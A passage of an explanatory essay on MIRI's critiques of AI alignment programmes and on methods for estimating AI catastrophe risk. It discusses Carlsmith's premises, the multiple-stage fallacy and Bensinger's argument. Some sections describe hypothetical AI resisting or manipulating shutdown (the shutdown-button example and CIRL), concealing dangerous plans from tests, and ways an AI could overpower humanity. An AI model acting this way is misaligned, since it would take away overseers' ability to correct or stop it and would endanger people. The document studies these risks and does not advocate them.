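OpenAI later adopted a plan to use AI for alignment research, and Google DeepMind now has a team working on automating such research. Some people more hopeful than Yudkowsky still have reservations. *How hard a problem is alignment* suggests that alignment may not be extremely hard and offers a rough guess that the field is 10% to 20% of the way there, but expresses discomfort with an AGI aligning itself unsupervised.

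### Plans with other aims

Owen Cotton-Barratt and others had proposed training AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it was plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knew how to make a highly capable AI reliably produce as much diamond as possible, even though diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. He argued that truthfulness is harder to specify because it depends on what the AI's operators understand and on what counts as manipulating them. He concluded that the plan assumed a solution to the alignment problem.

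The person who wrote most of the truthfulness paper's alignment appendix replied that the paper had never claimed to solve alignment. The appendix had said that work on truthfulness would meet many of the same difficulties as work on alignment. Soares was therefore correct that the proposal did not remove those difficulties, but he was judging it as an attempt to solve alignment, which it was not.

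Stuart Armstrong works on extending an AI's goal correctly to new situations. In one experiment, his group trained an image classifier on faces whose expressions always matched the words written on them. They then showed it mismatched images, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, to test whether it would detect that its labels might refer to either the expression or the word. Soares thought having an AI ask people about such cases was worth doing but shallow. Armstrong replied that asking was a minor part of his method. He wanted the AI to generate several possible versions of its goal, including at least one that humanity would survive, and then choose safely among them.

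Soares was more encouraging about John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds form many of the same concepts because the world divides naturally in certain ways. If this were true and researchers understood it well enough, they might be able to find human concepts inside an unfamiliar AI and direct the AI towards them. Soares doubted that concepts were natural enough for this, but he counted the work as a real attempt on the central problem. He had the impression that Wentworth was hardly working on it, but Wentworth corrected him, saying he spent most of his time on how minds represent such concepts.

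### MIRI's own research and the shutdown problem

Yudkowsky and Soares were also pessimistic about MIRI's work. Its best-known failure was the search for an agent that pursues a goal but lets people shut it down, without trying to make them do it. In an example with invented numbers, an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if somebody presses a shutdown button first, which has a 20% chance of happening. The agent expects 8 points if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables the button, so it disables it. If the designers instead give it 12 points for being shut down, it scores higher when someone presses the button, so it may trick or frighten people into doing so.

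Armstrong suggested making the agent indifferent, an idea that MIRI explored in a 2015 paper. The designers add a correction, *C*, to the agent's score whenever someone presses the button:

*C* = E(task score | not pressed) − E(shutdown score | pressed),

where E(…) is the score that the agent expects in each case. It now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by preventing a press or causing one.

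But an agent like this plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It will accept a bet that gains it one point if nobody presses and loses it 100 points if somebody does, even if a press is very likely, because the correction makes up for the loss. It also has no reason to keep the button working. MIRI and its collaborators considered many other ideas, and Soares told Shah that these too left an agent that wanted to be shut down, made foolish bets or still resisted correction. MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict between pursuing a goal and accepting correction was superficial, but Soares wrote that "we failed".

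Shah proposed a different approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI does not know exactly what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. While it is uncertain, it has reasons to ask questions and avoid irreversible actions. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would stop listening once it had learned enough. That would be harmless if it had learned the right goal, but if its initial assumptions about how behaviour reveals wishes were slightly wrong, it would become confident of the wrong goal and people could no longer correct it. Shah agreed that such an AI would eventually refuse to be shut down, but maintained that his example was still useful because it showed that a goal-directed AI can in principle work out what people want and help them get it.

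Soares had a higher opinion of the theoretical work of Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI supported. He believed they were studying aspects of thinking that were confusing and mattered for alignment. But he expected such work to take about a century at the past decade's rate of progress. He thought the odds of success might improve if fifty people were trying it instead of three to six. He acknowledged that selection partly explains his favourable view of these researchers, because MIRI funded or offered to fund nearly everyone whose work he thought could help in this way.

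MIRI's later turn to policy and communications is a larger change than it may seem, because in 2022 Soares was also dismissive of political plans. He thought the chance of getting AI companies to cooperate had passed by late 2015, and that global regulation "can't be done", though he encouraged people to prove him wrong.

### The companies' plans since 2025

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies' understanding of AI to alchemy and argue that none of the companies has an alignment plan that works even on paper. At least one reader took the book's phrase about present techniques to include the plans that companies intend to follow. On that reading, the book's central claim might not apply to a sufficiently different plan, but the book does not make clear how different the plan would have to be.

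Leike replies on behalf of the companies that they do not need a complete plan in advance, because each model is only somewhat more capable than the last and developers can improve their safeguards as they go. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky still fears there is not enough time, and in his May 2026 post he still expected one decisive first try.

### Which objections recur

MIRI had a specific objection to each programme, but three other objections recur. The first is that the method does not address the stage at which an AI's abilities generalise but its alignment does not. The second is that any version safe enough to use would be too weak to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. The third is that the work would take too long.

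| Programme | Objection particular to it | Misses the generalisation stage | Too weak if safe | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People can only label reliably what a weak AI does | Yes | Yes | – |
| Amplification and distillation | The quick AI copies the slow process imperfectly | – | Yes | Yes |
| ELK | The reporter may not understand new concepts | Yes | – | Yes |
| Interpretability as of 2022 | It warns of danger without removing it | Yes | – | Yes |
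| AI doing alignment research | The AI must think about dangerous subjects | – | Yes | – |
| Separate AI services | One service may itself be an AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truthful AI | Truth is hard to specify | Yes | – | – |
| Armstrong's goal extension | Tests on image classifiers may not carry over | Yes | – | – |
| Natural abstractions | Concepts may not be natural enough | – | – | – |
| MIRI's theory | Every design for accepting shutdown has failed | – | – | Yes |

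Most proponents responded to the objection about generalisation without showing that their method would survive that stage. Shah agreed that the plans he considered did little to address it, but he thought a sharp left turn unlikely. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Christiano was the main exception, arguing that his group was already working on the ways abilities might outrun training.

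The generalisation objection applies to six of the ten programmes in the table, slowness to five and weakness to four. Soares counted about 15 approaches, including political ones and a proposal to breed or engineer cleverer people. He thought at least nine assumed the central problem away or tried to avoid it, two more might add a little safety if someone else solved it, and only about four attacked it directly. MIRI supported three of these last approaches. The nine overlap a good deal, since four are versions of the hope that ordinary training, done with some care, will turn out well.

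## Does multiplying the steps to catastrophe give a fair estimate?

Even if every research programme has a serious gap, we still need a way to estimate how likely catastrophe is. One way is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this in 2021 and got about 5%. A blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 got 2.6%. MIRI's staff think such answers are much too low and partly blame the method.

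### Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%

Carlsmith's report, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", estimates how likely a certain kind of AI system is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith based his estimate on six premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. Soares later gave his own figures for the same premises.

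| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.46 |
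| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 2.38 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% | 13.4 |

Soares chose these six figures quickly, as a check on his main answer, which used a shorter argument from Carlsmith's appendix. That argument has three premises: people will be able to build the systems, safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones will disempower humanity. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares gave these premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought this was a bit too low, partly because the premises left out some ways that catastrophe could happen. He attributed most of the remaining chance of survival to the possibility that humanity had more time than he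 expected.

Carlsmith treated his numbers as uncertain. He gave a range of 0.1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Little of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates comes from disagreement about when AI will arrive. Both versions of the argument start with the premise that people can build the systems, and Carlsmith gave that premise 65%. In the short version, his other two premises must multiply to about 8% to give his total of about 5%, while Soares's multiply to 90%. The six-premise version shows that they differ most over how hard it is to build safe systems and whether a large disaster would grow into a total one.

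### What each man said about the premises

Soares thought that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Fifteen years earlier, people could point to things AI could not do, such as recognising images or playing Go. AI had since done nearly all of them, and he found that people could no longer name a specific obstacle. Carlsmith replied that people might understand AI too little to recognise the obstacles. He compared it to copying a human brain onto a computer, where 50 years of good neuroscience may have covered less than half the distance. Progress since 2021 supports Soares's view of this premise, but even certainty about it would raise Carlsmith's original overall estimate only from 5% to 8%.

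Yudkowsky later ridiculed Carlsmith's 80% estimate for incentives, describing it as the chance that anyone would even try to build AI that acts as an agent. Other LessWrong users pointed out that the premise was narrower, requiring strong incentives to build systems with all the abilities Carlsmith had listed. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

Soares thought that, to lead to catastrophe, alignment only had to be too hard to solve between the time one team built a sufficiently capable AI and the time somebody used one recklessly. He did not assume it was harder than any problem humanity had ever solved. He compared hoping that alignment would be easy to hoping that new code would have no bugs. He also expected developers to behave badly under pressure. In one of his examples, an AI draws up plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until the plans no longer show up in their tests.

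Carlsmith thought that the heads of AI companies would react much more strongly if they saw such plans. He also expected researchers to have years to work with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem. He expected companies to introduce AI gradually and withdraw it when something went wrong. He thought it possible that AI systems would just do what people trained them to do. Soares had said that training them to do so would take time and some mastery of what goes on inside the system.

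They disagreed about disasters for two reasons. Soares thought that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so humanity might never get a warning of that size. He also expected humanity to waste any warning it did get. He argued that the coronavirus pandemic had cost about $10 trillion, and governments still would not ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous.

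Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. He thought this could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb countries that built large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but did not expect one, because so few systems would be able to do that much damage and still be stopped.

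Carlsmith described his disagreement with Soares as an accumulation of smaller ones. He gave more weight than Soares to favourable possibilities on many questions, including how easy alignment is and how competently institutions behave, so he often had real doubts about premises that Soares put above 90%. This suggests that they mostly disagreed about the world. Soares accepted that this disagreement was large, but thought the format of the argument had also lowered Carlsmith's estimate.

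### The multiple-stage fallacy

The complaint is older than Carlsmith's report. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early free-for-all among the candidates to an endgame at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but bettors on prediction markets gave him about 75%.

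Yudkowsky used this case in a Facebook post to introduce what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities. He accepted that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. Silver's mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already won four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the others.

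An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong, in which case he passes each stage with probability 90%, and a 90% chance of being weak, in which case he passes each with probability 40%. His chance of passing the first stage is 45%. Using 45% for all six stages gives a 0.8% chance of passing them all. But a candidate who passes four stages is probably strong, and his chance of passing the fifth is 77%. The correct chance of passing all six is 5.7%, about seven times as high.

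Forecasters can make this mistake even if they know to estimate each stage's probability as if the earlier stages had already happened. Yudkowsky thought people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

Yudkowsky described two other errors. People may treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can be reached without it. He did not think this had mattered much for Silver's forecast, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Trump never needed the sixth stage, because he won so many delegates that there was no convention fight. People also prefer middling probabilities, particularly if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. The markets' 75% implied about 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other, figures that might have sounded rash without the markets' support. If people are unwilling to give such high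 figures, a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky said he had never reasoned by multiplying stages and advised everyone else not to. Soares did so in 2021, but only to answer Carlsmith in Carlsmith's own terms.

### Did Carlsmith commit it?

Soares argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

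If splitting the argument into more steps lowers the estimate, Carlsmith should have got a noticeably higher answer with three steps than with six. He got about 5% both times, but this is only weak evidence in his favour, because he knew his first answer when he wrote the second and may have made them agree. Soares's estimate did fall, from 77% with three steps to 69% with six. His probabilities for the individual steps were all close to 100%, though, so the format had less room to distort them than Carlsmith's.

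Missing routes to catastrophe can't explain much of the gap either. When Carlsmith asked what his premises left out, Soares mainly mentioned people accidentally releasing dangerous systems that did not look attractive to use. Carlsmith doubted that the missing cases made up more than half of the total risk. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

Soares had a better case when he argued that Carlsmith hadn't updated enough between steps. If very few systems can do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to disempower everyone, the fifth premise will usually hold when the fourth does. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising his figure for the fifth premise to reflect a closer connection between the two. Raising that figure from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%, which is still far below 77%.

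Soares also wanted people to break survival into steps. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%. These were not his own estimates. He used them to show that equally modest guesses can produce a high risk of catastrophe if survival is the outcome with several requirements.

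Carlsmith found this helpful but answered that humanity might survive without all three. For instance, a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving whenever at least one requirement was missing, its overall chance would be about 46%, not 22.5%. People using a list like this first have to decide whether every item on it is necessary.

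Carlsmith thought that whether multiplying the steps is fair depends on the subject. Multiplying many small probabilities is right, in his view, for a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. But if several steps share a hidden cause, he thought a good argument should make that cause a premise. In Trump's case, the cause might be that he was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggested a fast takeoff, general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He saw less reason to connect how hard alignment is with how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but still thought survival was the outcome that requires many things to all happen.

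### When multiplication is valid

A LessWrong commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is false. The rule is a theorem, so an estimate isn't wrong just because its author multiplied. The commenter thought Yudkowsky and Soares had identified two real mistakes, treating optional stages as required and failing to update after each stage, but that too many people on LessWrong remembered the fallacy's name without having read the explanation.

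Yudkowsky's second example is less convincing than Silver's forecast. He called a blog post by Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that a company would freeze him after death and people would later revive him. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every figure conditional on the earlier steps and had said so in a footnote. For example, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics company would fail assumed that society had not collapsed.

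Kaufman had also considered routes other than running a scan of his brain on a computer, and put the chance of physical revival below 0.1%. He admitted that his first version gave too much weight to unspecified problems, but he had corrected this in a later one. He rejected the suggestion that he was looking for reasons to be sceptical, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

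One of Yudkowsky's defenders still thought Kaufman had probably updated too little. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that everything would go well through the end of his years in storage. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics becoming large and successful, that would also make revival more likely. Someone estimating about 30 probabilities can easily miss such connections. The defender's guess is plausible, but it does not show which of Kaufman's numbers were wrong or by how much.

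Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to estimate how many of the people who see an offer will buy, and he said it worked much better than guessing the final figure directly. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Both accounts rely on memory rather than measurement, and Yudkowsky supported his warning with only two examples, one of which Kaufman disputed, so there is no good estimate of how often the method fails.

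Another LessWrong user looked for evidence in the figures that several reviewers had given for Carlsmith's six premises. Of the 15 pairs of premises, 13 were positively correlated, so reviewers who gave a high figure for one premise tended to give high figures for others. The user warned against putting much trust in this result. The correlations suggest that people's general outlook affects all their answers, but not that any particular reviewer forgot to update between steps.

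### A blogger's five stages

The book's reviewer, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that nothing has prevented it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
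| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He thought Trump's early successes made his later ones very likely, whereas humanity could still avoid extinction after failing at several of these stages. Harms replied that a person can say they are assuming the earlier stages and still not do it properly. The blogger had defended his total by taking "the outside view on each step", that is, relying on general uncertainty. Harms gave an example of how this can go wrong in the other direction. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each year of the next century, which sounds safe for any single year, they get a 63% chance of extinction.

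Harms doubted that people would never build superintelligence, but he did not press the point. He also complained that the blogger had counted a possible ban in this stage. That objection concerns how people use the final estimate, not the multiplication itself. Leaving the stage out raises the final estimate only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

The dispute over ordinary training is mostly about what probability to give that step. The blogger took the friendliness of current models as evidence that training works. Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned and that these models look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. He argued that slaveholders who trained an AI on their own ratings would get one that defended slavery. A commenter pointed out that the blogger had used the name of this rating-based technique loosely, to mean current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that he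 had misread the blogger and that his own argument was too narrow. The blogger had also conceded to Harms that current models were not so much nice as lacking in agency. That concession weakens the blogger's evidence for 70%, but it doesn't establish what the figure should be.

Harms did find an error in the blogger's estimate for better alignment methods. This stage assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet the blogger's reasons for optimism included directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which is part of ordinary training. They also included reading the AI's written reasoning, which he had already cited as a reason to think ordinary training works. He might be able to explain why a more careful version would succeed after the usual one had failed, but he needed to do so. If the chance of success at this stage were 40% instead of 70%, his overall estimate would double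 to 5.2%.

Harms objected that, for the near miss, the blogger wanted an AI strong enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch, and that a ban after a near miss should be counted with the bans in the first stage. The chance of a ban at this point does need updating, since governments that have let companies get this far are probably less willing than average to impose one.

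But most of the disagreement is about politics. The blogger pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Harms answered that countries had kept building reactors, and he expected governments to respond to a disaster by taking over the research and racing each other. He also divided the stage into five requirements: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win and then keep the technology banned. At 80% each, these multiply to 33%. Harms was also multiplying steps here, so his result depends on five guesses. Using 33% instead of 60% would raise the blogger's original total to 4.3%.

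On the last stage, the blogger suggested that an AI might need experiments it could not carry out in secret. Harms replied that by this point people have already failed to stop the AI, so it may not need secrecy. This is a fair objection, and another case of the blogger not updating enough. The blogger's other reason, that there may be no cheap technology capable of killing everyone, does not depend on secrecy. Harms answered it by describing other ways an AI could win, such as using robots with guns or persuading people to hand over control. Here the two disagree about what a superintelligence could do. Dropping the stage would raise the original total to 3.2%.

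Harms also complained that the blogger had left out routes to catastrophe. Some of these omissions don't undermine the 2.6%, because that figure covers only misaligned AI, and the blogger had separately put the risk from other uses of AI at about 8%. Harms had a stronger objection when he asked about a world in which nearly all AI systems are aligned but a single rogue one can hold humanity hostage. The blogger's second stage could succeed for most systems and still leave that danger, so he should either have lowered his 70% or added a separate risk.

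Together, these corrections matter much more than any one of them. With a 40% chance for better methods, a 33% chance for a near miss and no chance that the AI is too weak, the total is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.67, or about 11%, which is four times the blogger's figure. To raise it much further, Harms has to show that ordinary training is less likely to work than this estimate assumes. If it had no chance of working, the total would be 36%, and reaching MIRI's near-certainty would also require far lower chances for better methods and shutdowns.

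Harms recommended replacing the five stages with two: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, things might still turn out fine. This makes it easier to see that the blogger's numbers imply a 97% chance that things would turn out fine if someone built it. Harms thought anyone that confident was either overconfident or uninformed. But a shorter list is also biased if people prefer middling numbers. Someone who knew nothing about AI might give a 50% chance that humanity builds superintelligence and a 50% chance of disaster if it does. The result would be a 25% chance of catastrophe, nearly ten times the blogger's estimate.

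## Do the estimates rest on many separate failures or on one claim?

In Harms's two-stage version, most of the disagreement is about how likely things are to turn out fine if somebody builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good outcome is very unlikely. They could think so because they see so many separate dangers that humanity is almost bound to succumb to one of them, or because they are very sure of a single claim that, if true, means nearly every plan would fail. If the dangers are separate, refuting one of them changes the estimate very little, but if most of them depend on one claim, doubts about that claim should lower the whole estimate.

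### If one successful programme is enough

Humanity would seem to need only one alignment programme to succeed, so ruin requires all of them to fail. Being pessimistic about each programme is not enough to make anyone sure of that. If there are ten programmes and each independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

To bring this down to about 5%, each programme's chance would have to be only 0.5%.

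The programmes might share an obstacle, though. Suppose all ten fail if the obstacle exists, and each has an 80% chance of success if it doesn't. If there is a 12.5% chance that it doesn't exist, each programme still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 65% to 12.5%. So a pessimist about the whole field must either give each programme a tiny chance of success or have a reason to expect them to fail together.

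For Soares, the sharp left turn is such a reason. He wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that every viable plan would probably have to deal with it. MIRI's leaders raised it against six of the ten programmes tabulated earlier.

Soares blamed neglect of this obstacle more than its difficulty. He compared overcoming it to mastering a new scientific field, which humanity has done many times. Researchers would probably have to do it before they had much experience with general AI, though, and he did not expect most people to see the need until it was too late. He therefore expected the programmes to fail together partly because of what researchers choose to study, which could change within a few years, unlike facts about how minds generalise.

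Soares was also less sure of individual technical claims than one might expect from his overall estimate. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a training scheme he had chosen to be unusually safe. Developers would make a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, then train it to imitate a particular alignment researcher using roughly ten rounds of reinforcement learning. Soares expected even this to go wrong. He thought the model would need general habits, such as gaining resources and removing obstacles, to make real discoveries, and would pick these up long before it learned to avoid obviously dangerous actions reliably.

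Soares was about 85% sure of this claim. Karnofsky thought that someone who had studied the question in much more detail might reasonably reach 70%. But Soares added that this was only one of the dangers, and that his near-certainty of doom came "from doom being disjunctive" rather than from near-certainty about claims like this one.

Several dangers together can make ruin more than 99% likely, even if no single danger is that likely to be fatal. If each danger is independent and has an 85% chance of being fatal, humanity has a 15% chance of surviving one, a 2.3% chance of surviving two, and a 0.3% chance of surviving three. This reasoning works only if the dangers are separate, so that humanity could escape one and still die from the next.

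### If survival has many requirements

Soares gave his fullest account of the separate dangers in his July 2022 post. He listed 16 things that had to go right, sorted them into three groups, and said the list was incomplete.

The world's situation has to allow somebody to use AI well. There must be some way to use an early AGI to stop the world from being destroyed, and a leading organisation has to know about it and accept it. The organisation also needs enough time to build its AI, align it and use it. Soares thought this very likely meant that it had to be several years ahead of everyone else, or that all its rivals had to be cautious and friendly. Finally, no government can intervene clumsily and stop the organisation from using its AI this way.

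Researchers have to solve alignment well enough for good people to use the solution. They need a central role in building the AGI, and they need to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They must do much of this work before they have an AGI to study, unless the world can refrain from using misaligned AGIs until the researchers finish.

The organisation must tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, even when its experts disagree. Staff who spot warning signs may need a great deal of influence. The organisation must also avoid leaking its technology or splitting up in a way that creates new competitors.

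A list like this can produce a very low probability of success. If humanity had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 16 requirements, it would have a 19% chance of meeting them all. At 80% each, the chance would be 3%. Soares, who had criticised Carlsmith for multiplying steps, asked whether he was now making the same mistake in reverse.

He accepted that the requirements were correlated, mainly because the same civilisation has to meet all of them. He also said some could substitute for others, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. He concluded that no matter how many problems he listed, his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's future competence.

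He then named competence as the one variable he knew of that could overturn his whole argument. Humanity would quickly have to become much more competent about AGI than it appeared to be about everything else, which he did not expect. His main evidence was the American response to COVID. He said the federal government had banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that the states had bought. He also suspected that technical people, who could see the mess in their own field, assumed the policy people had things under control, and that the policy people assumed the same of the technical people.

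A small model with invented numbers shows what this does to the estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is competent. A competent world meets each of three requirements with probability 0.8, and any other world meets each with probability 0.1. The chance of meeting all three is

0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.2%.

Each requirement on its own has a 17% chance of being met. Treating the three as independent would wrongly give 0.17³, or about 0.5%, which underestimates the chance of survival by a factor of ten. Correlation therefore makes ruin less likely here, whereas it made ruin more likely in the example of the ten research programmes.

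In this model, the world is competent in 98% of the futures where humanity survives, which fits Soares's description of his own doubts. But the model does not quite support his claim about a minimum. With six requirements instead of three, the chance of survival drops to 2.6%, and with 16 it is about 0.3%, although the chance of a competent world is still 10%. The chance of survival stays near 10% only if a competent world would meet practically every requirement, however many there are.

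In this model, Soares can get above a 90% chance of ruin only by assuming that the chance of a competent world is below about 19% and that an incompetent world would fail very reliably. If an incompetent world met each requirement half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the chance of ruin would be 84%. Whether an ordinary, muddling world could do that depends on how demanding the requirements are, so Soares needs a claim about their difficulty as well as pessimism about competence.

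*AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to Soares on LessWrong, disputes several of his requirements. It gives a probability of more than 95% that there is a workable way to use early AGI, provided the other requirements are met. It also says that alignment researchers have basically already been integrated into AGI development. Another critic complained that Soares had stated his beliefs without arguing much for them, so readers could judge them only by their own sense of plausibility. This critic thought the defence department was a better guide than the health agencies to how the United States would handle AGI, and considered the department capable of measures such as blocking exports of chip-making equipment to China.

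These objections weaken individual items, but the argument can still hold without a few of them. It would be weakened more if the remaining items all depended on a claim that critics could dispute. One LessWrong user, who agreed with Soares that alignment was hard, noticed that many of his scenarios relied on that belief and said this made the argument less disjunctive than it seemed.

### Bensinger's version

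Bensinger also set out the argument as a whole. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard source that gave the case for ruin as premises and a conclusion. Bensinger answered that people's actual reasons were many lines of evidence rather than a neat deduction, but he wrote one anyway, speaking for himself and not for his colleagues. It is about AI that can reason as well as people in all the hard sciences, and it has four main premises:

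1. If such an AI understands its situation and does not value human survival, it will want to kill everyone if it can.
2. Such AIs will not value human survival.
3. Developers will make early ones powerful enough to kill everyone.
4. Nobody will make a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination before such AI arrives.

Bensinger called the first three premises "strong defaults" that would hold unless somebody made a breakthrough. He added a linking premise that ruin is very likely if the other four are right.

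In this form, the argument for ruin works only if all four premises are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. For that chance to reach 90%, the premises must average more than 97%. Bensinger foresaw that a critic might accept each default but deny that they were strong enough together, and he replied mainly that he found the linking premise obvious.

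Ruin could still happen if one of his premises failed. For example, somebody might make a breakthrough in alignment that was not good enough, or that the most careless company ignored. The 66% is therefore a minimum probability of ruin for someone who gives these figures. Still, MIRI's argument looks conjunctive when Bensinger writes it as a proof of ruin and disjunctive when Soares lists what survival needs. The form depends on which outcome the writer starts from, and we can't tell from it how likely ruin is.

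Two people had made opposite criticisms of Bensinger's earlier list of basic reasons. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, thought that MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, since it depended on people reacting too late and failing to cooperate. He thought this made it sound overconfident, because people do not believe that sociology can make such predictions. Stefan Schubert pointed out that nine of Bensinger's ten reasons were about AI and only one about society's response. He considered the list a good warning but a poor forecast, because a forecast has to include how people will respond to the warning.

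In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023), Bensinger replied that he needed only weak claims about society. One was that if fifty large AI companies could use a dangerous AGI, at least one would. Another was that humanity does not reliably increase its effort to match the difficulty of a problem. He said he had no detailed theory of politics and was only declining to predict that governments would do something far harder and stranger than anything they had done.

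The claim about fifty companies requires only a small risk from each. If each had an independent 5% chance of using the AGI recklessly, the chance that at least one did so would be 92%. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* uses the same reasoning but reaches a much lower total. It puts the risk from the first AGI project at about 5%, by multiplying the chances that the AI pursues goals in a dangerous way (35%), that its developers fail to align it (25%), that it gets access to the outside world (75%) and that it is strong enough to take over (80%). Its estimate for all projects together is about 25%. If fifty projects each carried the same risk as the first, the total would be 93%, but the estimate assumes that later projects will be safer because developers will have had practice and help from aligned AI. A large number of developers makes ruin nearly certain only if the risk from each stays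 high, so the argument still depends on how hard alignment is.

Schubert saw a tension between being unsure how society will respond and being nearly sure of doom. Bensinger agreed, and called his uncertainty about society one of his largest reasons for hope. A plausibly even larger reason was that nobody knew exactly how hard alignment was. But he thought avoiding catastrophe would take such an unusual response that he could be fairly confident it wouldn't happen, even without knowing what would happen instead. Even if a public panic delayed superintelligence from 2035 to 2055, he would still very much expect catastrophe.

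Moskovitz objected that whether people use AI safely is itself a question about society. Bensinger granted much of this. He said the difficulty of alignment also depends partly on social facts. How reckless other people would be with the same technology affects what the AI has to do, and that affects how hard it is to align.

Bensinger and Soares emphasise different things. Soares says his argument would fail if humanity became much more competent. Bensinger says his relies on the problem being hard and strange, and assumes little about society except that it behaves as usual. Both compare what solving the problem requires with what humanity is likely to do, and both expect ruin if the gap is large. They might give the same probability and still respond differently to news. A treaty that secured a twenty-year delay would be a sign of the competence Soares doubted, but Bensinger had already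 said that such a delay would probably not be enough.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time, and that humanity would not come close to that before the world ended. He later became somewhat less pessimistic, after the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that advanced chips depend on one supply chain with a single manufacturer of lithography machines. Controlling chips might then take only as much cooperation as the First World War. His estimate of the effort needed had fallen, so he could be more hopeful without thinking any better of governments.

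Bensinger's pessimism about governments also depends partly on a technical forecast. He wrote that MIRI's arguments for sudden and rapid gains in AI ability were possibly the main reason it expected less from governments than other people did. Counting fast progress and a poor political response as two separate dangers would exaggerate the case, because the first is much of the reason for expecting the second.

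### The multiple-stage fallacy in reverse

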